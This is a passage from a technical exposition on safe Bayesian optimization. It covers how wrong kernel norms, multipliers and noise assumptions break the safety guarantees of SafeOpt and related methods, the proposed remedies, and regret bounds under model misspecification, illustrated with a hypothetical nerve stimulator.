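| B = 8 instead of 2 | 3.2 | no |
| R = 3 instead of 1 | 2.6 | no |

SafeOpt uses the slope limit L later, when it extends the safe set. The lower bound at setting 2 is 6.8, which guarantees a value of at least 4.8 at setting 3 if L is 2, but only 3.8 if L is 3.

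Now suppose the patient's true comfort at setting 3 is 3, because the current starts to reach another nerve there. Under the assumed kernel, any curve through 8, 3 and 7 at settings 2, 3 and 4 has a norm of at least 13.7, so the limit of 2 was too low. The ratings contained no evidence of this because they all came from settings where the predictions were accurate. The device certifies setting 3 as safe, tries it and hurts the patient.

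Even then, the original SafeOpt doesn't withdraw the certificate. Its bounds never loosen, so the lower bound at setting 3 stays at 5.5 or higher however badly the patient rates it. After enough bad ratings, the new interval lies entirely below the old one. This is clear evidence that an assumption is wrong, but the published algorithm has no step for handling it.

A bound can also fail without causing an unsafe trial. The function may rise above the upper bound, or fall below the lower bound but stay above the safety threshold, or the search may never try the option wrongly certified as safe. Unsafe trials are therefore rarer than failed bounds, but a bad enough kernel produces many of both. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) ran SafeOpt on simulated problems with noiseless measurements of the safety function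 and a length scale three times too long. Halfway through a run of 50 trials, more than 30% of the trials so far had been unsafe, although SafeOpt's target is zero.

### A multiplier of 2

Even when the kernel and the noise level are right, the bounds can fail if the multiplier βₜ is too small. Fiedler and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the multiplier from the proof with a heuristic, usually a constant such as the 2 in the drone flights or the 3 in GoSafe.

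To see what this does to the bounds, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10. For each function, they made 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. On average, it failed to do so in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. (The proved multiplier would have been above 10, because the norm alone contributes 10.)

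The standard deviation across the functions was 3,882, which is larger than the average. The largest possible standard deviation for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average is about 4,450. So the failures were very unevenly spread. The bounds must have held almost always for many functions and failed most of the time for some others. A patient whose comfort curve resembled one of those others would get little protection from the method, even though it works for most patients.

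They then ran SafeOpt itself with a multiplier of 2. They set the threshold a little below each function's average, so that part of the range was unsafe, and supplied a slope limit 10% above the function's steepest slope. On the worst of the 100 functions, SafeOpt made at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The average across all the functions was 395 runs, or 3.95%. The worst case matters more than the average for a method meant to avoid any violation, because nobody knows beforehand which kind of function they have.

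### Real-β-SafeOpt

The repair that Fiedler and colleagues proposed is simply to use a proved multiplier. Their version, Real-β-SafeOpt, leaves the rest of SafeOpt unchanged and uses the multiplier that a program can compute from the trials:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

where det is the determinant and the other symbols are as before. (This form is for a surrogate noise variance λ of at most 1.) The user still has to supply B, R and δ. The determinant replaces the maximum information gain, which is hard to compute and makes the intervals wider than necessary.

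With the true norm and δ = 0.01, Real-β-SafeOpt had no violations in 10,000 runs on the function that had caused 2,862 before. The comparison across all 100 functions also included wrong values of B:

| Method | Never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
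| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

Final performance is how far the recommended option had climbed from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's highest value (100%).

With the correct norm, a million runs produced no violations, although the theorem allows violations in one run in a hundred. The proved bounds are evidently much wider than these functions needed. With such wide bounds, almost a third of the runs never started exploring, and more than two thirds never started when the assumed norm was twice the true one.

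The row for B = 2.5 is the most worrying. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, but on the worst one the violation rate was 13 times the permitted level. The average rate was below 1%, so someone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee held. This wrong norm also beat the correct one on everything except safety, so a user who chose B by how well the search went would pick the unsafe value.

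### Why the norm is so hard to know

Engineers often know roughly how fast a quantity can change or how large it can get. Fiedler and colleagues explain why the known formulas for the RKHS norm don't convert this knowledge into an upper bound on the norm. Some formulas require exact values of the unknown function and yield only lower bounds. Others express the squared norm as a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, with weights that grow rapidly with frequency. Using these would require the function's frequency spectrum, which a clinician doesn't know for a patient's comfort.

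In the stimulator example, variation too small for a patient to notice can make the norm large. Suppose comfort falls along a straight line, except that at five neighbouring half-steps it is alternately 0.1 points above and below the line. No patient could feel this ripple, and rating noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hide it. But under the example's kernel, the curve has a norm of at least 22, compared with 1.5 for the smoothest curve through the first two ratings, 8 and 7. The ripple adds only 0.4 points per step to the slope, so it would hardly affect a sensible Lipschitz constant.

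The norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norms of several simple functions under three Matérn kernels, a common family that allows rougher functions than the kernel in the example. The norms of sin(2πx) are 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. A function with a sharp corner, such as a V, can have a small norm under the roughest of the three kernels and an infinite norm under the other two, so no value of B is correct if the kernel is too smooth for the function.

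A user can't safely choose B by trial and error. Starting with a small B and raising it after each violation allows the violations the method is meant to prevent. Starting with a large B and lowering it until the search starts exploring avoids harm at first, but exploration starts when the bounds are narrow enough to certify something as safe, and by then they may no longer be correct. Fiedler and colleagues similarly point out that someone who tunes the heuristic multiplier until violations stop is no longer solving the original problem, which requires safety from the first trial.

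The assumption is still standard. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a known norm bound, arguing that nothing can be certified without some assumption about the unknown system. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) widens the confidence bounds to allow for an approximation error, but the user has to know its size. The remedies below are attempts to replace the norm bound with something easier to know, to estimate it, to fix a different assumption, or to manage without a correct model.

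### Relying on the slope alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Fiedler and colleagues kept the rest of SafeOpt and changed the rule for the safe set to

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ { x : yₜ₋₁ − E − L · |xₜ₋₁ − x| ≥ h }

where yₜ₋₁ is the latest measurement and E is the largest possible measurement error. If E is 2 points and L is 1 point per step, a single rating of 8 at setting 2 certifies every setting from 0 to 4, because 8 − 2 − 2 = 4.

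The proof is as short as SafeOpt's. The true value at xₜ₋₁ is at least yₜ₋₁ − E, and moving to x lowers it by at most L · |xₜ₋₁ − x|. If L, E and the seed are right, every trial is safe. The guarantee has no failure probability δ because it doesn't depend on the noise averaging out.

The surrogate still determines which certified option to try, but its errors can only waste trials. Users can therefore set the multiplier to 2, change it during the run or refit the kernel without affecting safety. In the comparison above, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to the small multiplier, which made the search bolder than correct bounds would have allowed.

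The researchers calculated L from the test functions themselves and knew the noise limit, so the absence of violations isn't independent evidence of safety. The experiments show that LoSBO explores well when both numbers are right and the noise is tiny. In the main tests, the noise never exceeded 0.01, while the functions' values could in principle reach 10.

One drawback of LoSBO is that it loses SafeOpt's second guarantee, that the algorithm eventually finds the reachable optimum. The proof depends on the surrogate helping to determine the safe set, so it doesn't carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some functions, though they haven't come across one.

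The guarantee also requires knowing L and E. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving a Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say that practitioners must judge the assumptions case by case. Estimating L during the search would be circular, since the trials used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

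SafeOpt and LoSBO both work on a grid of options, which becomes impractical with more than about three adjustable settings. A second variant, LoS-GP-UCB, applies the same safety rule without a grid, and Fiedler and colleagues ran it on a test function with ten inputs. Avoiding the grid is important for recommender systems, where an option may have dozens of features, but the slope limit has to hold across all of those features at once.

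### Estimating the norm from samples

A finite set of measurements gives only a lower limit on the norm. Among all the functions that pass through the measured points, one has the smallest norm, and a program can compute it. The real function passes through the same points, so its norm is at least as large. In the stimulator example, if the two ratings are exact, the norm is at least 1.5, but it could still be 15.

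Wenzel and colleagues found a principled way to extrapolate. As the points get closer together, the smallest norm rises towards the true one. For certain kernels and sufficiently smooth functions, they proved that the shortfall shrinks like a power of the spacing q between points. Their first algorithm computes the smallest norm on a series of ever denser grids and fits the curve

(smallest norm)² ≈ c − c′q^b

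The number c is the predicted value at zero spacing, so its square root estimates the norm. The second algorithm is meant to give an upper limit. It measures how much the fitted function changes from one grid to the next, extrapolates those changes as a shrinking series, and sums the series.

On simple functions of one variable, with up to 513 sample points, both algorithms came very close to the true norm. For a sine wave whose true norm is 21.192 under one of the kernels, the estimate was 21.190 and the upper limit 21.288. Wenzel and colleagues state that the second algorithm always gave an upper limit, but their results contain a tiny exception. For the same sine wave under the roughest kernel, it gave 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. An error of that size would hardly affect a safety decision, but it shows that the result is an estimate and not a proved limit. Wenzel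 and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms are partly heuristic, because the theorem describes ever denser grids and any real grid is finite.

They also tried the first algorithm on a controller for a simulated chemical reactor, where it estimated a norm of 45.96. Using this value and 50 random samples, they computed error bounds that held at all 10,000 points of a grid.

A controller like this suits the method because it is a known program that anyone can evaluate thousands of times without noise or danger. The only difficulty is that each evaluation is slow. In safe exploration, the function is usually unknown, and evaluating it can be noisy or dangerous. But the method needs exact values across the whole range, including the unsafe part, before the cautious search can begin. It also needs dense grids, which limits it to a few dimensions, and it doesn't yet cover the smooth kernel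 used for the stimulator. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy or restricted measurements to future work.

### Sampling the noise

The usual multiplier assumes that extreme measurement errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution of known scale R, and that R is the same for every option. Either assumption can be false, since some sensors occasionally give wildly wrong readings and many measurements are noisier for some options than for others.

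Instead of deriving a new formula for each kind of noise, Tokmak and colleagues draw samples from it. In each round, their program draws a number of simulated errors and takes the largest as a limit, ēₜ, on the size of the real error. More draws make it less likely that the real error is larger. With the settings in their experiments and one measured function, the first round needs 71 draws and the hundredth needs 158. These limits then replace R in the multiplier:

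βₜ = ‖f‖ + √(c/λ) · √(ē₁² + … + ēₜ²)

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the kernel and the options tried. ‖f‖ is still the RKHS norm, which the user must know. In this method, it also supplies the slope limit, so a norm that is too low makes the bounds too narrow and the steps between options too long at the same time.

In a simulation with well-behaved noise, the new method performed about as well as standard safe optimization. In a second simulation, where the noise had heavier tails and grew with the value of the option, the standard method made unsafe trials and the new one did not. But the comparison was lopsided because the researchers gave the standard method an R of 0.00001. At an option of 0.5, the actual noise had a standard deviation of about 0.11, roughly 11,000 times as large. The test therefore shows the danger of setting R far too low at least as much as the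 danger of heavy tails. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation, but the noise in that test was normally distributed.

With this multiplier, repeating a setting helps much less than usual, which is its main drawback. Errors usually cancel partly in an average, but the multiplier allows for the possibility that they all have the same sign. It therefore grows with the number of trials about as fast as the standard deviation at a repeated setting shrinks. However often the device repeats a setting, the interval there never becomes much narrower than one error limit on either side. Tokmak and colleagues don't prove in general that the search finishes in finite time, though the multiplier grew slowly enough in their robot experiment.

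### Allowing a chosen rate of violations

SAFE-BOCP, by Zhang and colleagues, drops all assumptions about the shape of the safety function. In return, the user has to accept violations at a rate α, which can be small but not zero. The method builds on online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's margins of error according to how often they have failed so far.

The simplest version assumes that each trial reveals without noise whether it was safe. The algorithm keeps a running tally, dₜ, and updates it after every trial:

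dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + r(eₜ − α′)

Here eₜ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, r is a step size, and α′ is a target that differs slightly from α to make the final sum correct. A higher tally means a larger multiplier. When the tally is 0 or below, the multiplier is 0, so the algorithm certifies anything whose predicted mean is above the threshold. When the tally is 0.95, the multiplier is 1.96. When the tally is 1 or above, the multiplier is infinite, and the algorithm may use only the safe seed.

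In a run of 100 trials with α = 0.1, r = 2 and an initial tally of 0, α′ is about 0.086. A violation on the first trial raises the tally to 1.83. Each safe trial lowers it by 0.17, so the device must stay within the seed for five trials before it can explore again. Since seed options are safe by assumption, the tally can't keep rising, which limits the whole run to 10 violations. The proof doesn't use the kernel, the norm or the slope, so this limit holds even if the surrogate is completely wrong, and the only consequence is a poorer search.

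The limit applies only to the total, not to when violations occur. After 50 safe trials, the tally in this example is −8.6, and six violations in a row could follow before the algorithm retreats to the seed. A long safe stretch makes the method less cautious because it leaves more of the allowance unused.

In the simulation with the wrong length scale, SAFE-BOCP kept its violation rate below the chosen limit of 30% throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20. SafeOpt exceeded that limit and reached 94.5% by trial 25. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the film-recommendation test with real ratings and a stricter threshold, counting any film the user rated below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. Ten users each received 100 recommendations. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm of 3, missed its target of no violations, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within each violation rate the researchers chose.

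When measurements are noisy, an unsafe trial can look safe. The second version counts a trial as a violation unless its measurement exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. The margin is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm misses no real violation during the run. This brings back one assumption, that the measurement errors are independent and the chance of a large overestimate has a known limit.

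### What the remedies would need from human ratings

To use LoSBO, the device would need limits on how sharply comfort can change and on how far a single rating can exceed the patient's average. A doctor can at least discuss the first limit, but no physical law keeps comfort from dropping suddenly, and no useful limit exists if slightly more current starts a seizure.

The second number, E, is harder to choose. The 0-to-10 scale doesn't provide it, because a patient might give a setting with an average of 3 a 10 on a very good day. If ratings scatter normally with a standard deviation of 1 and E is 3, there is still a 13% chance that at least one of 100 ratings will exceed the average by more than E. LoSBO never removes an option from the safe set, so one inflated rating can permanently add a bad setting to it. The device could treat the average of ten ratings as a single measurement. An E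 of 1 would then be about as cautious as 3 was before, provided that the ten ratings are independent and the patient doesn't just repeat yesterday's answer. This would take ten times as many trials, and the guarantee would still hold only with high probability.

Norm estimation can't use raw ratings. A ripple of 0.1 points on five neighbouring half-steps already requires a norm of 22, so ratings that scatter by a whole point would make the estimate extremely large. A program could instead estimate the norm of a learned approval model, which it can evaluate at every setting without noise and without hurting anyone. It could also calculate the model's steepest slope. But both numbers would describe the model rather than the patient. If nobody has rated a narrow painful band, the model will probably smooth over it, and its slope and norm will both be misleadingly small.

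The sampling method for noise would need about 14,000 error draws for a run of 100 trials, so the errors would have to come from a fitted noise model rather than from a patient. To fit that model, researchers would need many repeated ratings of the same setting by the same person. They would need to do this for several settings if some are harder to judge than others. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 71 is typically around 2.5 points, so a setting would need an average rating of about 6.5 before it could be certified from its own ratings against a threshold of 4.

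SAFE-BOCP makes the fewest assumptions about the comfort curve, but noisy ratings quickly use up its allowance of violations. For 100 trials with δ = 0.05 and normal rating noise with a standard deviation of 1, the safety margin is about 3.3 points, so any rating below 7.3 counts as a violation. A setting with an average comfort of 7, well above the threshold, would count as unsafe in about 60% of its trials, and the device would keep returning to the seed. Zhang and colleagues describe how to estimate the chance of large errors from noise samples instead of assuming it, but by their formula this margin would require more than a million samples. Their film test avoided the problem by treating each person's recorded rating as exact. With a medical device, even exact ratings would miss any harm that the patient doesn't notice (a judgement error), so SAFE-BOCP would not count that harm as a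 violation.

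## How much regret is guaranteed, and what does a wrong model add?

A wrong model can waste trials as well as make them unsafe. The waste is easiest to work out for GP-UCB, which has no safety rule and always tries the option with the highest upper bound:

xₜ = argmax μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜ σₜ₋₁(x)

An option's upper bound can be high because its predicted value is high or because the surrogate's prediction is uncertain, so the rule of choosing the highest upper bound both exploits and explores. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved the first bounds showing that the rule's average regret goes to zero.

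### Why average regret shrinks

Suppose the confidence bounds contain f at every option and every time. Then f(x*) is at most the upper bound at x*, which is at most the upper bound at xₜ, because GP-UCB chose xₜ. The value f(xₜ) is at least the lower bound there. The regret of one trial is therefore at most the width of the interval at the option tried:

f(x*) − f(xₜ) ≤ 2βₜ σₜ₋₁(xₜ)

So a trial can be costly only if the surrogate was uncertain about that option, and in that case the trial also teaches it a lot. The information gain adds up how much the trials have taught:

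½ Σₜ ln(1 + σₜ₋₁²(xₜ)/λ)

In the stimulator example (s = 2, ℓ = 2, λ = 1), a first rating at setting 2 contributes 0.80. A second rating would add only 0.29 at setting 2, 0.67 at setting 4, and 0.80 again at setting 8, which is too far away for the first rating to provide information about it. A hundred ratings would add up to 3.0 if they were all of a single setting, and to 80 if they were of unrelated options.

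The maximum information gain γ_T is the largest total that any T trials could reach. Srinivas and colleagues combined it with the inequality for a single trial. The sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, and the squared widths add up to at most a constant times β_T²γ_T. This gives

R_T ≤ β_T √(C T γ_T), with C = 8s² / ln(1 + s²/λ)

How fast γ_T grows depends on the kernel. For the linear kernel, which only allows straight lines or planes, Srinivas and colleagues proved that γ_T grows no faster than d log T, where d is the number of adjustable settings. For the squared-exponential kernel, used in the stimulator example, the limit is (log T)^(d+1). The multiplier β_T grows like √γ_T when f is a fixed function with a bounded norm, so average regret R_T/T shrinks at least as fast as γ_T/√T. For both kernels, γ_T/√T goes to zero because any power of log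 T grows more slowly than √T. The best option tried is at least as good as the average one, so simple regret goes to zero too.

The bound on average loss shrinks slowly. For the stimulator, with a norm of at most 2 and δ = 0.05, it is roughly 5 points per trial over a thousand trials, 2 points over ten thousand and 1 point over a hundred thousand. Actual losses are usually far smaller. In simulations on a grid of 1,000 options, Srinivas and colleagues found that GP-UCB did better with a multiplier less than half the size their theorem prescribes. These results concern regret in the patient's average numerical rating and don't automatically extend to regret in true value or to learning from comparisons.

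For rougher functions, the number of settings matters much more. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) showed that for Matérn kernels with smoothness ν and d settings, the information gain grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. With ν = 2.5 and one setting, that is T^(1/6). With ten settings it is T^(2/3), so γ_T/√T grows and the bound above no longer guarantees that the average regret falls. More elaborate algorithms have a regret of order √(γ_T T), which no algorithm can beat by more than logarithmic factors for these kernels, according to *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025). Even with these algorithms, halving the average regret with ten settings takes about 64 times as many trials.

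The regret bound is better if f is a random draw from a known Gaussian process. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, proved that GP-UCB's regret then grows only like √T, up to logarithmic factors, for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) relaxed the smoothness condition to ν > 2. But these bounds hold for most functions the process might produce, and a particular patient's comfort curve may not be one of them.

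### The price of safety

SafeOpt's theorem bounds the time the search needs to find a good option, but not the cumulative regret on the way. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) proved the first cumulative regret bound for this safe setting, using an algorithm they call SGP-UCB. The algorithm maximizes an objective f and must keep a separate safety function g at or above a threshold h.

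For the first T′ trials, the algorithm picks options at random from the safe seed. After that, it follows GP-UCB but considers only options whose lower bound on g is at least h.

The first phase has to last until the best option is certified, because otherwise the second phase could go on missing it forever. Amani and colleagues compare the algorithm with the best option that clears the safety threshold by some margin m, so g(x*) ≥ h + m. The lower bound on g at x* is at worst two half-widths below g(x*), so it reaches h once the standard deviation there is at most m/(2β). That takes

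T′ = 8λβ_T² / (κm²)

trials, or slightly different constants for some kernels, where κ measures how varied the seed is. (There is also a minimum length that doesn't depend on m.) If D is the largest possible difference in value between two options, the total regret is at most

R_T ≤ D T′ + β_T √(C T γ_T)

The first term is the regret added by the safety requirement, and the second is GP-UCB's ordinary regret. The first term grows only logarithmically with T, so average regret still goes to zero. But it is large if the best option is only just safe, because halving the margin m makes the first phase four times as long.

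Unlike SafeOpt, Amani and colleagues' method doesn't need a slope limit, and its benchmark is the best safe option anywhere (allowing for the margin) rather than the reachable optimum. But they assume that f and g are random draws from known Gaussian processes, and the seed must be varied enough to determine the whole safety function. Two seed settings are enough if g is a straight line along the dial, but if g follows the squared-exponential kernel, their analysis needs a number of seed options of order (d + log(T/m))^d, which quickly becomes unrealistic as d grows.

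Even where two seeds are enough in principle, they may be too close together. Suppose the seeds are 1.5 and 2, as before, and the estimate of g is 0.1 too low at 1.5 and 0.1 too high at 2. A straight line through those estimates is 2.9 too high at setting 9. With seeds at 1.5 and 5.5, the same errors would make it only 0.28 too high. κ accounts for this effect of spacing. When the seeds are close together, κ is tiny and the first phase is very long.

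Amani and colleagues compared the algorithms on simulated problems with 100 options and 500 trials. When the seed was large, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt because those two couldn't reach the best option. With a small seed, SGP-UCB did poorly. A version that skipped the first phase never expanded its safe set properly, and its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of trials. Amani and colleagues ended the first phase when the safe set had stopped growing for 20 trials, or after 100 trials at most, rather than using the theoretical T′. They acknowledge that the constants in all such guarantees are loose.

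SGP-UCB can certify a setting on the far side of a harmful band because its model of g tightly constrains the values g can take there. If the real g departs from that model, the seed trials may not reveal it.

### A model that is off by ε

The previous section treated a wrong model as a false assumption about the norm or the kernel. Bogunovic and Krause measure instead how far off the model is. They assume that some function f̃ with a norm of at most B lies within ε of the real function at every option:

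|f(x) − f̃(x)| ≤ ε for every x

Here ε is the model error, not the tolerance in SafeOpt's theorem. Allowing for this error is often more natural than bounding the norm of the whole function. The ripple of 0.1 points, which no patient could feel, gave the comfort curve a norm of at least 22. With ε = 0.1, the bound only has to hold for the smooth curve without the ripple.

The surrogate now receives ratings of f but is trying to learn f̃, so each rating is off by up to ε, and the error at a given setting is the same every time. Averaging doesn't remove it. Bogunovic and Krause showed that after t trials, these errors can shift the predicted mean at x by at most

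ε √(t/λ) σₜ(x)

The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the ratings, with weights wᵢ, so errors of up to ε in the ratings can shift it by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|. The surrogate's variance at x already includes λ Σwᵢ² for the rating noise, so Σwᵢ² is at most σₜ²(x)/λ. Since there are t weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits Σ|wᵢ| to √(t/λ) σₜ(x), and the shift to ε√(t/λ) σₜ(x).

When ε is known, the remedy is to widen the intervals accordingly. EC-GP-UCB (for "enlarged confidence") tries the option with the highest value of

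μₜ₋₁(x) + (βₜ + ε√(t/λ)) σₜ₋₁(x)

The argument for GP-UCB then still holds with wider intervals, but the extra width adds a penalty of order εT√γ_T to the regret bound. Averaged over T trials, the penalty is about ε√γ_T, which rises slowly as the information gain grows, so the bound on average regret no longer goes to zero. For the stimulator, an ε of 0.1 adds almost 2 points per trial to the bound after a thousand trials and more than 2.5 after a hundred thousand.

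Some penalty proportional to εT is unavoidable. Bogunovic and Krause imagine a function that is zero everywhere except at one point on a continuous range, where its value is ε. A smooth function with a small norm lies within ε of it everywhere, so the assumption holds. An algorithm will almost certainly never try that one point, so every trial returns zero and loses ε. The example is artificial, and it wouldn't work on a dial with 21 settings, where a program could try them all. But it shows that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below ε when its model is wrong by ε.

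Both regret bounds extend to Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the surrogate and tries that function's best option. *Bayesian Optimization on Networks* (2025) proves a version for misspecified models.

### When nobody knows ε

EC-GP-UCB needs ε as an input, and it isn't obvious how anyone would know it. If the program leaves ε out and runs plain GP-UCB, the analysis fails at the best option x*. Part of the regret then depends on how uncertain the surrogate is about x*, and a misleading early prediction could permanently keep the algorithm from trying x* or anything near it.

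Bogunovic and Krause's solution is a second algorithm, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, which doesn't rely on optimism. It works in episodes, each twice as long as the one before. Within an episode, it always tries the option with the largest standard deviation, regardless of how good the ratings are. At the end, it computes the predicted means from that episode's ratings alone and drops every option whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound. Then it starts again with the remaining options.

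The bounds it uses for this are the ordinary ones, with no allowance for ε, so they may be wrong, and the algorithm may discard the best option in the first episode. But the resulting loss is limited. In an episode of n trials, spreading the trials by uncertainty reduces every remaining standard deviation to about √(γₙ/n). Multiplying this by ε√n limits the shift in any prediction to about ε√γₙ, however long the episode is. A wrongly discarded option can therefore be better than the best survivor by only about twice that amount. Because episode lengths double, there are too few episodes for these losses to accumulate much. The total regret has the same order as EC-GP-UCB's, up to logarithmic factors, and the algorithm doesn't need ε as an input.

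Dropping options for good only makes sense if the same options are available each time. For a recommender whose catalogue changes, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of EC-GP-UCB, each with a different guess at ε. A master program divides the trials among the copies to keep their regret guarantees about equal, and discards any copy whose results are too poor to be consistent with its guarantee. This recovers nearly the same overall regret bound, provided that the sets of available options are independent random draws.

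### Removing the extra factor

The penalty εT√γ_T is larger than the unavoidable εT by a factor of √γ_T. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, ignoring constants, √γ_T after a thousand trials is about 1.8 with one adjustable setting and 10 with ten settings. With ten settings, a model error of 0.1 points could therefore add a whole point of regret per trial.

The factor can't be removed in general, because linear models are a special case of kernel models, and on some linear problems with d features every algorithm loses about ε√d per trial. Maran and Szepesvári's *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* shows that the loss is smaller than this worst case for many common kernels.

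Their algorithm starts with a single surrogate for the whole range of options. Once a region contains enough trials, the algorithm splits it in half along every dimension and fits a separate surrogate to each part. It always tries the option with the highest upper bound in any region. The added width is now

ε √(N/λ) σ(x)

where N counts only the trials in the region that contains x. Smaller regions need more trials before they split again (with ν = 2.5, halving the width multiplies the number by 32). This schedule keeps the information gain within each region so low that it contributes only logarithmic factors. Errors in the ratings at setting 2 can then no longer distort predictions at setting 9, because the two settings belong to different surrogates. The total regret comes down to order √(γ_T T) + εT, apart from logarithmic factors. For ten settings and ν = 2.5, this also improves the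 part that has nothing to do with misspecification, from a bound that says nothing to one whose average goes to zero.

The proof depends on two conditions on the kernel's eigenfunctions, the basic shapes from which it builds functions. When the kernel is restricted to a small cube, the weights of these shapes must shrink at a certain rate as the cube gets smaller, and the shapes must stay bounded. Both conditions hold for Matérn kernels. The algorithm also needs ε and the norm limit B as inputs, so it loses the phased method's advantage.

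Maran and Szepesvári's second result applies to data already collected by sampling options at random, which is roughly what a company has when it fits an approval model to a fixed set of ratings. The amplification of ε then equals the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which the fitting procedure can magnify a bounded error. For one-dimensional kernels built from sine and cosine waves, with less weight on higher frequencies, this constant grows only logarithmically as the fit becomes more flexible. The usual kernels on a bounded range don't automatically have this form, but versions that wrap around at the ends do. Random sampling is the bigger obstacle in a safe search, because it would include harmful settings.

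### Low regret is not safety

GP-UCB, EC-GP-UCB, the phased method and the region-splitting method have no safety rule, and they all tend to choose options about which they have little data. After ratings of 8 at setting 2 and 7 at setting 4, with the proved multiplier of about 5, GP-UCB's next trial is around setting 8.5, more than four steps from any rated setting. The upper bound there is 15.0 and the lower bound is −4.9.

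Allowing for a wrong model makes this worse. EC-GP-UCB adds a larger bonus for uncertainty when ε is larger, and the phased method always picks the most uncertain option. Both are sensible ways to avoid missing the best option, but they would be reckless when treating a patient.

A regret bound limits the number of violations when f is also the safety function. Each violation adds at least f(x*) − h to the regret, so there can be at most R_T / (f(x*) − h) violations. If the best setting is worth 9 and the threshold is 4, each violation adds more than 5 points. The stimulator's bound of about 5 points per trial over a thousand trials therefore allows every trial to be a violation. Over a hundred thousand trials, the bound allows about a fifth of them to be violations. With a misspecified model, the bound on average regret never goes to zero, so the fraction of violations it allows doesn't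 either.

### A safe version of the enlarged bound

Bogunovic and Krause don't consider safety constraints, but their lemmas lead directly to a safe rule. The rule derived below is not a published theorem.

Three errors can separate the predicted mean from the real value f(x). The surrogate's prediction of f̃ can be wrong by up to βₜσₜ₋₁(x), as in the well-specified case. The model errors in the t − 1 earlier ratings can shift the mean by up to ε√((t − 1)/λ) σₜ₋₁(x). Finally, f itself can lie up to ε below f̃. Subtracting all three gives

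lowₜ(x) = μₜ₋₁(x) − (βₜ + ε√((t − 1)/λ)) σₜ₋₁(x) − ε

With probability at least 1 − δ, f(x) is at or above this bound for every option at every time. A program that tries only its seed and options with lowₜ(x) ≥ h is then safe for the whole run, by the same argument as for SafeOpt. The safe version subtracts from its lower bound the same extra width that EC-GP-UCB adds to its upper bound.

The added width depends on where the trials have been. If a share p of the trials were at setting x, then σ(x) is at most √(λ/(pt)), so the added width is at most ε/√p. This bound is close to ε when nearly all the trials are at x. At a setting far from every trial, σ(x) stays near its starting value s, and the added width is about εs√(t/λ), which keeps growing as the device collects ratings elsewhere.

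Take the patient who rated settings 2 and 4 of the stimulator 25 times each, with averages of 8 and 7, and let ε be 0.2. The table gives the added width and the complete lower bound after those 50 trials, and again after 500 trials at the same two settings with the same averages:

| Setting | Added width, 50 trials | Lower bound, 50 trials | Added width, 500 trials | Lower bound, 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
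| 2 | 0.28 | 6.3 | 0.28 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 4.8 | 1.58 | 3.7 |
| 4.5 | 0.61 | 3.3 | 1.68 | 2.3 |

At setting 2, which gets half the trials, the added width stays at 0.28 and the lower bound rises as ratings accumulate, but at the two untried settings the lower bound falls. Without any allowance for model error, setting 4.5 would just pass, with a lower bound of 4.07 after 50 trials and 4.17 after 500. With an allowance of 0.2 points, it fails both times, and by more after 500 trials. The device can't try setting 4.5 until that setting is certified, and it can't reduce the uncertainty there without trying it. Expansion can therefore stall even when every setting involved is comfortable.

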